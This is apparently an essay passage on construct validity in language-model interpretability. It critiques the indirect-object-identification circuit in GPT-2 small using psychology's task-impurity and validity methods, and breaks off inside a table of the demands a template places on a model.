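# Task impurity and construct validity in mechanistic claims about language models

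## Circuits, templated tasks and the example of indirect object identification

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts do. Language models are neural networks that continue a text by predicting its next word. The typical result of this research on language models is a circuit, a small subset of the model's components and connections that its discoverers say produces a given behaviour. Researchers have described circuits for adding two numbers, naming a country's capital and choosing which of two people in a sentence receives a gift.

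To find a circuit, researchers need many examples of the behaviour that they can score automatically. They usually write a few sentences with slots, fill the slots with different words, and check whether the model predicts the one correct next word. Such a set of prompts is called a templated task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that a "task" in this field is a human concept with no formal specification, and that only the dataset gives it definite content. A circuit found on one sentence template might therefore be the mechanism of a general ability, such as following who did what in a story, or a trick that works on that template. Psychologists have the same problem with tests on people and call it task impurity, because a score on any task also reflects processes other than the one of interest.

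### How researchers find a circuit

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model adds to the list at every token position, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel. Attention heads move information through the stream from one position to another. A head gives each earlier token a weight, which is how strongly it "attends" to that token, and brings over a weighted mix of the information at those positions. MLP blocks (small networks within each layer) work on one position at a time. Most circuit studies take heads and MLP blocks as their units, and "component" means either. At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.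 A higher logit means a higher probability.

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given prompt) with zero, an average or a value from another prompt. If the behaviour then collapses, something in it depended on that component. Zero is the crudest replacement. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are seldom zero when a model runs normally. A zero can therefore put the later layers in a state unlike anything they normally process, and the resulting damage may be poor evidence of what the component does.

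In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. If copying an attention head's activation from the second run into the first shifts the prediction from "are" towards "is", that head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

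Once they have a candidate circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare its score with the full model's. This is a test of faithfulness. In the version that Hanna and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both use,

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the score on the task, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores as well as the model. The value can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. A common procedure is to take the smallest circuit that reaches some threshold, often 80 or 85%.

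Faithfulness is averaged over a dataset, so a high score doesn't show that the dataset contains only one task. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by pooling addition problems with prompts about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box prompts, and the circuit found for the box prompts alone scored 0.12 on addition, so neither was much use on the other task. Yet the standard method, run on the pooled data, returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box prompts.

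### Twenty-six heads in GPT-2 small

The field's best-known example comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. One prompt reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". The dataset also includes prompts that name Mary first. John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is its indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which is very small by present standards.

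The prompts came from 15 templates, each in two name orders, filled in with 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. In thirteen templates one person gives the other something, and in the other two one person speaks to the other after an argument. Wang and colleagues' main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to Mary being about 35 times as probable as John. GPT-2 small assigned the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the correct name's probability averaged only 49%, and most of the remainder went to words other than the two names. The logit difference does not include those words. It measures the choice between Mary and John, not how the model comes to predict that a name is next.

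The ablation method narrows the target further. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's activation with its average over prompts from the same template that contained three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no correct answer. This average preserves whatever those prompts share, including the grammar of the sentence, but removes information about which names are present and which one is repeated. The choice is sensible, but it means the search can find only heads that help to pick one of two names while the model's handling of the sentence's structure stays in place.

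The circuit, according to the study, implements a three-step procedure:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that measures a head's effect along one chosen path. They identified 26 heads and grouped them into seven classes.

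| Class | Heads | Role on the IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
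| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

The support for these roles varies, but it is strong for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. In the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), they separated a signal for which name to avoid from a signal for the position of its first occurrence. Reversing only the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so that the model favoured John, while reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77. The circuit therefore relies more on the name's position than on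 its identity. Two of the duplicate token heads attend to earlier copies of a token even in strings of random tokens. The researchers say they skipped further checks on this class for lack of time.

With every head outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 87%. That figure measures the difference between two names' logits, averaged over these templates. It covers only the attention heads, since the researchers left all the MLP blocks running. When they knocked out every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The study gives the circuit's size as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, but the circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the 144 in the model.

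The study reports what remained unexplained. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. A search for sets of heads whose removal would most separate the circuit from the model found some that left the two 3.09 apart, almost as much as the whole effect. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the full circuit did, although it was clearly a less complete account.

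### From a template to "who did what"

The paper states two different rules for the task. The introduction defines it as predicting the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, while the three-step procedure drops the name that occurs twice. Only the first rule concerns who is giving and who is receiving. Both rules produce the same answer on all 15 templates, so no score on those prompts can distinguish between them.

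Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the middle of their prompts so that the rules would give different results. In the new prompts, John and Mary go to the store, then comes "Mary had a good day", and then John hands over the milk. Mary is still the recipient, but both names now occur twice. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. The rate was 0.4% in a control where the extra mention was of John instead of Mary, so the added sentence alone was not the cause. The change should not have affected a model that relied on grammatical role, while a model that could only discard repeated names would have had no name left to choose. GPT-2 small still got more than three quarters of the prompts right, so it has some other way of choosing the name that the three steps leave out. The researchers say they did not fully understand what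 happens inside the model on these prompts.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the IOI template to three name tokens in a row, one of them a repeat, with no verb or object. A model with one layer and two attention heads learned to output the unrepeated name every time, while a model with a single head could only divide its probability between the two names. The result is good evidence that a system can solve the pattern without representing an event, but poor evidence about how GPT-2 small works, because the toy model trained only on this task and on all 60 possible sequences. Adhikari nonetheless introduces IOI as a benchmark for "coreference-like reasoning", that is, for working out which words refer to the same person.

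Other descriptions have drifted in the same direction. The title of the 2022 paper refers to *a* circuit in one named model. The abstract on the conference page for *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28 heads and says the task "requires logical reasoning", a phrase that the later text drops. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, the interpretability researcher Nanda calls it the task of "understanding that" the sentence should end in Mary. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) says the task models "predicting the recipient of an action". Hanna and colleagues classify it as situation modelling, the ability to track the state of a discourse, because they say a model must recognise that people cannot give things to themselves, though they allow that world knowledge might be enough instead. Li and Subramani classify the same task as information retrieval.

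Later work has come to treat the circuit as a fixed object. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) write in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* that it achieves 87% of the performance of GPT-2 small. This wording closely follows the original, but out of context it sounds like a claim about the model as a whole. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, reports that researchers described "the full circuit", which is more than Wang and colleagues claimed. An answer from OpenAI's GPT-5, reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), refers to "the IOI circuit" and its "canonical heads" and credits the work to Anthropic. IOI also remains a standard test for new methods, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability techniques, includes it with 43 templates.

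The experiments of 2022 showed that certain heads matter for choosing between two names on certain prompts, and gave decent evidence for a procedure that those heads carry out on those prompts. They did not test how a language model tracks who did what, but a reader who puts these descriptions together will believe that researchers have found this out. None of the descriptions is absurd on its own, since a person who reads the sentence does work out who gets the drink, and it is natural to describe a task by how people do it.

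The habit is common beyond IOI. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) report a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They judged that about half the claims allow a stronger reading than the evidence supports. Recurring patterns included treating patching results as evidence of "THE circuit" and generalising from a single set of prompts to behaviour in general. The count depends on how strictly one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", and Joshi and colleagues blame an immature vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

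*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) supports the wider reading. It responds to the common complaint that each circuit explains only one task, and presents evidence that findings about the IOI heads carry over to other tasks. If that holds broadly, the heads do something more general than complete the template. They might still only do something like "copy the item that nothing has ruled out", which is useful in many tasks but falls far short of understanding a gift. Only prompts outside the original templates can decide between such readings, and researchers have since run the circuit on many of them.

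### Probes and directions

Much interpretability work does not trace circuits. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to read out some property, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the higher the probe's score for the property. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes. Neither technique identifies the components that compute the property, but the same question applies because both start from a chosen set of prompts.

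*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined probes for the kind of reasoning a problem calls for. One of the datasets offered two answer options per question and the others four, and format alone was enough for a probe to separate the classes perfectly. Wording can matter as well. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for truth on bare statements with probes on the same material after an instruction to judge correctness. On factual recall tasks, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers, so they had almost nothing in common. Probes from differently worded instructions agreed closely with one another, so not every change of wording alters the direction much.

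Joshi and colleagues discuss refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that the information is present there, but not that the layer computes refusal or that later parts of the model use that information. Steering that makes the model refuse shows that the intervention changes refusal under the test conditions. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether the same direction would matter for a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards.

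## How psychologists separate an ability from the task used to measure it

In the Stroop task, which dates from 1935, people see colour words in coloured ink and name the ink colour. Most are slower to say "red" when the word BLUE appears in red than when a row of asterisks does, because they read the word automatically and it interferes with naming the colour. The score is the extra time in milliseconds. Psychologists commonly treat this score as a measure of inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic response, much as interpretability researchers treat a model's choice between "Mary" and "John" as a measure of its ability to follow who did what.

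The extra time depends on more than inhibition. Snyder, Miyake and Hankin (2015), in *Advancing understanding of executive function impairments and psychopathology*, list colour processing and the speed of articulation among the other influences on the score. According to Naber, Vedder and colleagues (2016), in *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences*, popular models of the task also allow for other differences in how people process colours and words. A fluent reader who is slow with colours might therefore show a long delay despite good inhibition. Noise, such as a moment's inattention, also affects the score. Subtracting the asterisk times removes some of these influences, but only where both kinds of trial use the same processes to the same degree.

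Psychologists met this problem most often in research on executive functions, the general-purpose control processes that include inhibition. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, call it the task impurity problem and cite work by Burgess and by Phillips from 1997. They argue that it is unavoidable, because a control process can be observed only when it acts on some other process. A test of inhibition has to give people something to inhibit, so it also involves reading, vision or movement. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence of poor control, and a low correlation between two tests is weak evidence that they measure different control abilities, since one test may depend on language and the other on spatial skill.

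Researchers therefore often label tasks loosely. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, number or shape, and the rule changes without warning. Miyake and colleagues found that different researchers had described it as a test of set shifting, inhibition, flexibility, problem solving and categorisation. Each description sounds reasonable, but nobody had reported an independent test of any of them. Researchers have labelled the IOI task in much the same way.

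### Several tasks and one common factor

The usual remedy is to give the same people several tasks that all require the ability but otherwise have little in common. To measure inhibition, Miyake and colleagues used the Stroop task and two others. In the antisaccade task, a square flashes on one side of the screen just before a target appears briefly on the other, so people miss the target if they glance at the square. In the stop-signal task, people press a button to classify words as animals or not, but must hold back the press when they hear a tone. People have to suppress a spoken word in the first task, an eye movement in the second and a button press in the third.

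The analysis then divides each person's score on each task into three parts:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \lambda_j F_i + S_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

Here $F_i$ is person $i$'s level on the factor that the tasks share, and $\lambda_j$, the loading, is how strongly task $j$ depends on that factor. $S_{ij}$ covers skills that only task $j$ requires, and $E_{ij}$ is error, which changes from one occasion to the next. Psychologists call $F$ a latent variable because they infer it from the scores rather than observe it directly.

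To make that inference, they scale the scores and the factor to a variance of 1, and assume that the task-specific parts and the errors are unrelated to the factor and to one another. A task's squared loading is then the share of its variance that comes from the common factor. The correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings, because the factor is all they share.

Three tasks are then enough for a rough calculation by hand. Among Miyake and colleagues' participants, Stroop scores correlated 0.20 with antisaccade scores and 0.18 with stop-signal scores, and the antisaccade and stop-signal scores correlated 0.19 with each other. Multiplying the two Stroop correlations and dividing by the remaining one cancels the other tasks' loadings:

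$$\lambda_{\text{Stroop}}^2 = \frac{0.20 \times 0.18}{0.19} \approx 0.19$$

The loading is therefore about 0.44. An exploratory factor analysis of all nine tasks in the study gave 0.43, which means inhibition explained about 18% of the variance in Stroop scores (0.43 squared). The study also reports each task's reliability, which is how consistent its results are when it is repeated. The Stroop task's reliability was 0.72, so about 28% of the variance was error. The remaining 54% came from stable differences between people in whatever else the Stroop task requires.

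| Task | Loading | Common factor | Error | Specific to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | 0.43 | 18% | 28% | 54% |
| Antisaccade | 0.44 | 19% | 23% | 58% |
| Stop-signal | 0.38 | 14% | 8% | 78% |

These shares are approximate because each task also had small loadings on the study's other factors. The stop-signal task is the most reliable of the three but the least pure. Repeating it would rank people in nearly the same order, but most of the differences between them would be unrelated to the ability the other two tasks share.

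### What Miyake and colleagues found

The participants were 137 students at the University of Colorado at Boulder, who spent about three hours on the tests over two sessions. Besides the three inhibition tasks, they did three tasks for shifting and three for updating. Shifting is the ability to switch between operations, such as adding 3 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next. Updating is the ability to revise what one holds in memory, such as the last four letters in a list of unknown length.

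No two of the nine tasks correlated above 0.34. Miyake and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which tasks belong to which factor and then check how well that structure reproduces the observed correlations. A structure with three related factors fitted well, significantly better than one with a single factor and better than one with three unrelated factors. The three factors correlated with one another at between 0.42 and 0.63, so they concluded that the three functions are separate but have something in common.

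The abilities were less clearly separate than this summary suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between updating and inhibition ran from 0.30 to 0.96, and treating the two as a single ability worsened the fit by barely enough to be statistically significant. Miyake and colleagues had also chosen a tone monitoring task to measure updating, in which people count high, medium and low tones separately and respond to every fourth tone of each pitch. In the exploratory analysis, however, the task loaded 0.35 on the inhibition factor and 0.22 on the updating factor. They suggested afterwards that people have to suppress the urge to keep counting when a counter returns to zero. Dropping the task did not change their conclusions, but experts had inspected it and misjudged what it mainly required.

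The researchers then used the three factors to check what more complicated tests measure. One was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs to reach a target arrangement. Psychologists often describe it as a test of planning. The inhibition factor predicted how many moves people took, and adding shifting or updating did not usefully improve the prediction. Most people make whichever move brings the disks visibly closer to the target instead of planning the whole solution, so they go wrong when the right move leads away from it. Of the participants' first errors, 68% came at points where the best move was to block the target peg temporarily.

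Miyake and colleagues add that the puzzle might depend more on updating if people used a more demanding strategy based on subgoals. What the score measures would then depend partly on how people solve the puzzle. The same could be true of GPT-2 small on the IOI prompts, where a correct answer does not show how the model reached it.

### When an interpretation of a score is valid

A common factor shows that some tasks share something, but not what they share. Calling that factor "inhibition" is an interpretation, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what justifies such an interpretation. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) define a construct as a "postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A construct needs validating when no single outcome can define the attribute.

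Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweating needs nothing more than this correlation. A researcher who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition. In Cronbach and Meehl's further invented results, the test correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety theory predicts this pattern and the ambition interpretation does not, so the results support the anxiety interpretation.

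Cronbach and Meehl call the set of predicted relations a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). The network links the construct to other constructs and to observable things, so researchers can predict which measurements should rise together and which should not. Claims about the construct are harder to test when the network is less specific. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

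Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure. They regard every test as a combination of a trait and a method, since a questionnaire about honesty reflects both honesty and the way people fill in questionnaires. With one trait and one method, nobody can tell the two influences apart. Researchers therefore need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and set out all the correlations in a table. Campbell and Fiske ask four things of it:

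1. Different measures of the same trait should correlate substantially. This is convergent validity.
2. They should correlate more highly than measures that have neither trait nor method in common.
3. They should also correlate more highly than measures of different traits that use the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relations to one another whichever methods are in use.

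All but the first concern discriminant validity, which requires measures of different constructs to agree less than measures of the same one. Campbell and Fiske expected many tests to fail, and most of their examples do. In one, from 1934, Kelley and Krey assessed schoolchildren's character by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Part of the table looks like this, with reliabilities in brackets:

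| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The two measures of courtesy correlate only 0.13. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty, which are supposed to be different traits, correlate 0.74, nearly as highly as the reliability of the ratings allows. Presumably the children based both ratings on a general opinion of each classmate. A researcher who had only the ratings would have seen two reliable scales and a plausible link between courtesy and honesty.

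A test can also be invalid because it correlates too highly with tests of other abilities. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its subtests correlated no more highly with one another than with subtests of general mental alertness. The test may have measured something real, but these correlations gave no evidence of a separate social ability.

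Samuel Messick later named two ways in which a test can misrepresent its construct. Construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the score that comes from something else, like colour processing in the Stroop task. Construct under-representation occurs when the test covers too little of the construct. Even if a test perfectly measured how well people resist reading colour words, we would still know little about how well they resist a second drink. Better controls can reduce irrelevant variance, but fixing under-representation requires a wider range of tasks. The IOI templates are open to both criticisms, because a model can succeed by spotting repetition and the templates contain only two people and a handful of situations.

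Denny Borsboom and two colleagues objected in 2004 that this tradition confuses validity with the evidence for it. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations cannot show that a test meets this definition. Among young children, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size does not measure reading. The definition is clear, and it requires researchers to explain how the attribute produces the score. It is less helpful for finding out whether an attribute such as inhibition exists, and most of the evidence on that question still comes from the older methods.

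### The remedy has not settled what inhibition is

Inhibition is a good test of the latent-variable method because psychologists have tried harder to isolate it than almost any other executive function. Friedman and Miyake (2004), in *The Relations Among Inhibition and Interference Control Functions*, tested 220 adults for three abilities called inhibition. Holding back an automatic response and ignoring distracting items were closely related, but neither was related to keeping out memories that are no longer relevant, so the word covered at least two things. Even tests with the same logic can give inconsistent results. Miyake and colleagues quote a 1997 remark by Rabbitt, whose laboratory had tried a wide variety of Stroop-like tasks and found no sign that some people were consistently better at inhibition across them.

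Later analyses found no separate factor for inhibition. In the revised model that Snyder and colleagues describe, all nine tasks share one common factor, and updating and shifting each have an additional factor. The researchers interpret the common factor as keeping a goal in mind and using it to guide lower-level processing. Once they had accounted for it, the inhibition tasks had nothing else in common. This result held in two independent samples. If it is right, the three inhibition tasks from 2000 did share an ability, but "inhibition" was the wrong name for it.

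The wider structure has also proved fragile. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, a 2018 review by Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues, re-analysed the published latent-variable research by simulating 5,000 samples. Sambol, Suleyman and colleagues (2023) report in *A true reflection of executive functioning or a representation of task-specific variance?* that the three-factor model and its revision met the usual standards of fit less than half the time.

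Sambol and colleagues suspected that some of the earlier successes came from tasks that were too alike. Several studies had measured shifting with three tasks that followed the same procedure and differed only in what appeared on the screen, such as shapes or letters and numbers. A factor built from those tasks could just as well represent fast processing or skill at alternating between two keys. When they gave 156 adults nine tasks with varied procedures, neither model fitted adequately. An exploratory analysis instead found a broad working-memory factor, a factor that mixed shifting and inhibition, and a factor that consisted of the Stroop task alone. This result casts doubt on the practice of changing the names and places in a template and treating the resulting prompts as a varied set of tasks.

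*Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* (Paap, Anders-Jefferson and colleagues, 2020) describes another study, in which Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer gave people eleven inhibition tasks and found no general ability. Each factor mostly reflected a single task. Rey-Mermet and colleagues concluded that each task measures a separate skill for dealing with the interference in that task, and that findings from one task "do not warrant generalization beyond the specific paradigm studied".

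Paap and colleagues also distinguish a phenomenon from a mechanism, a distinction they credit to MacLeod and colleagues. Slower responses on conflicting trials are a phenomenon. People could affect the delay through different mechanisms, such as suppressing the irrelevant information or boosting the relevant information, and some may exert no control at all. Calling the delay an "inhibition score" assumes one mechanism before anyone has tested for it. In Paap and colleagues' own study of 201 students, scores on such tasks did not correlate with self-reported self-control.

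These failures do not all show that the ability doesn't exist, because many of the tasks are unreliable. Unreliability limits how strongly two tasks can correlate, and the maximum is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the 2000 study, two of the updating tasks had reliabilities of 0.31 and 0.42, which gives a maximum of about 0.36. Their correlation of 0.34 looks weak but is close to that maximum.

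Scores on the inhibition tasks are usually differences between two reaction times, and someone who slows down to avoid mistakes can get the same score as someone with a different level of ability. Gärtner and Strobel (2021), in *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control*, gave six of these tasks to 190 people and could not find a satisfactory model using the standard scores. Combining speed and accuracy into one score improved the fit, but two of the six tasks still had no significant loading.

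Better tests may yet support the idea of a general ability to inhibit. Sambol and colleagues cite work by Draheim and colleagues in which scoring accuracy instead of reaction time produced more reliable tests and a coherent inhibition factor. Burgoyne et al. (2023) redesigned three classic tasks and tested them on more than 600 people. Internal consistency averaged 0.95, and scores from separate sessions correlated 0.67 on average, which is far better than most of the original tasks. However, the three new tests share a format, so Campbell and Fiske's question about method applies to them too. After two decades of work with many tasks and thousands of participants, psychologists still disagree about whether this general ability exists, which is a reason to be modest about any ability inferred from a single task.

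### From many people to one network

The latent-variable calculation works because people differ. If everyone had the same level of inhibition, inhibition would not cause any differences in their scores, and no factor would appear. A circuit study examines a single model. GPT-2 small has one average logit difference on the IOI prompts and one score on any other task, and one pair of numbers is not enough to compute a correlation.

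Scores on many separate prompts do not solve this, because they vary with the prompts and not with the model's ability. Researchers could test many models and treat each as a participant, but language models often share training text and design, so they are far from independent. A factor from such a study would also describe how scores vary across models, not identify a procedure inside any one of them, just as a factor found in 137 students does not show what happened in a particular student's head.

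Factor analysis also looks at differences between people's scores, while ablation shows what a task requires. The Stroop task requires sight, but among students with normal sight, vision explains little of the difference in scores, so it barely affects the factor. Covering their eyes would still reduce every score to nothing. Ablation is like covering the eyes because it reveals everything the task needs, including much that almost every other task needs too. A component can therefore matter a great deal to a templated task without having any special connection to the ability in the task's name. The equation for a score is still a useful way to picture the problem, but an ablation result has no loading to square, and a faithfulness of 87% does not mean that 87% of anything is due to the ability.

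The reasoning behind the varied tasks does carry over to circuit studies. Miyake and colleagues warned researchers who scan people's brains that a region found with a single task might serve some process peculiar to that task, even after a clever subtraction. They recommended scanning people on several tasks that share the target process and looking for regions active in all of them. This is also sound advice for finding components in a model, but someone has to know beforehand that the tasks share a process. Brain researchers could consult a separate latent-variable study, whereas interpretability researchers usually have only their own judgement about what a prompt requires. The tone monitoring task shows how that judgement can go wrong.

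Researchers who study networks have an advantage over psychologists because they can change an activation and so test the causal half of Borsboom's definition directly. Activation patching on the IOI prompts showed that certain heads influence the choice of name. Researchers still have to test the other half, which is whether what influences the choice is the attribute they have in mind.

The names of the parts are a poor guide to what they do. Long before Wang and colleagues named their "S-inhibition heads", Miyake and colleagues specified that by "inhibition" they meant deliberately suppressing a response, not lowering activation in an artificial neural network.

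## Stating the claimed capability and listing what the template also demands

Researchers choose the template's wording, the score, and the prompts that supply replacement activations before they look for a circuit, and these choices heavily affect what the circuit can explain. It is therefore worth first writing down which ability the circuit is supposed to explain and what else the prompts require.

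### Four strengths of claim

Claims about circuits differ in how far they extend beyond the experiment. Most fall into one of four levels, illustrated here with the IOI circuit.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Template | These heads matter for choosing between the two names on prompts like these | Ablation or patching on prompts from the templates |
| Algorithm | The heads find the repeated name, rule it out and copy the other one | Interventions on each step that change the output as the procedure predicts |
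| Capability | This is how GPT-2 small works out who receives something | The same effects on varied prompts that require the ability, and weaker effects on prompts that don't |
| Deployment | The activity of these heads predicts the model's mistakes in ordinary text | Predictions made in advance and checked on inputs from real use |

A broad claim does not always depend on the narrower ones. A probe can flag a behaviour even if nobody knows the algorithm that produces it, just as Cronbach and Meehl's researcher could predict sweating without knowing what the test measured. But the probe's success would not be evidence for any particular algorithm.

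Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the estimand, a term from statistics for the exact quantity that a method targets. For a template claim it could be

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L(x) - L(x \mid do(h_S := \tilde{h}_S))\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $S$ the components under test, $\tilde{h}_S$ their replacement activations and $L$ the score. The $do$ means that the researcher sets the activations by hand instead of letting the model compute them. In the faithfulness test by Wang and colleagues, $D$ was the 15 templates, $S$ every head outside the circuit, $\tilde{h}_S$ the averages from prompts with three different names, and $L$ the logit difference. The result was $\tau = 0.46$. A different choice for any of the four would have given a different quantity, possibly with a very different value.

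An algorithm claim needs a separate estimand for each step, such as the effect of reversing only the signal for a name's position. For a capability claim, $D$ has to represent all the prompts that require the ability, so researchers have to specify which prompts those are. For a deployment claim, $D$ is the prompts that users type. Researchers who estimate the effect on other prompts need to argue that it carries over to users' prompts, which Joshi and colleagues call a question of transportability.

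The kind of evidence matters as well as its reach. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. One counterfactual question about refusal is which change to the activations would have made a model refuse a particular harmful prompt that got past its safeguards. An average over many prompts does not answer this, because an average effect of 0.46 could be 0.46 on every prompt, or 4.6 on a tenth of them and zero on the rest.

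### Defining the ability

Researchers usually represent a capability by a dataset in which each correct answer requires that capability, as Wu and Barez (2025) describe in *Query Circuits*. Such a dataset is hard to build. A model can answer the IOI prompts correctly without working out who receives the drink, and even a prompt that did require this would require other things too.

Builders of language model benchmarks have the same difficulty. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were supposed to measure, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term (such as "harmlessness") had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.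 These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers who cannot find an agreed definition of a capability at least state what does not count as it, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. For IOI, a researcher might have written that picking the name that occurs only once does not count as identifying the recipient. Writing this down would have made it clear, before anyone ran the model, that the templates do not distinguish between the two.

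Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should define a capability more fully, by setting out how it relates to other capabilities and to simple tasks, before writing a test. Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. There, reasoning includes narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, and people who reason well also tend to do well on related abilities such as working memory. Borsboom's alternative requires the attribute to exist and to cause the scores. This seems to Freiesleben too demanding for language models, because interpretability research has mostly explained narrow things like addition or a model's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

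Even a small network of predictions would make a claim about IOI easier to test. If GPT-2 small identifies recipients, it should also handle "Mary was given a drink by". If the circuit is responsible for this ability, its heads should matter in that sentence too, and matter less when the model only detects a repeated word in a list. Because each prediction could fail, the label "recipient" makes a testable claim about the model as well as describing the prompt.

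### What the template demands

The next step is to go through a prompt and note everything that a model needs, or can use, to produce the right token. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the list includes at least these:

| Demand | Where it comes from | A way to test it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising names | "John" and "Mary" are candidates, while "store" and "drink" are not | Replace the names with other nouns |
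| Detecting a repeated token | "John" occurs twice | Use random strings with one repeated token |
| Tracking position | The earlier "John" can be the first or second name | Swap the first two names |
| Copying | "Mary" has to reach the end of the prompt | Ask the model to repeat an item from a list |
| Predicting a noun after "to" | "Gave a drink to" calls for a recipient, not a verb | Compare the probability of all names with that of other words |

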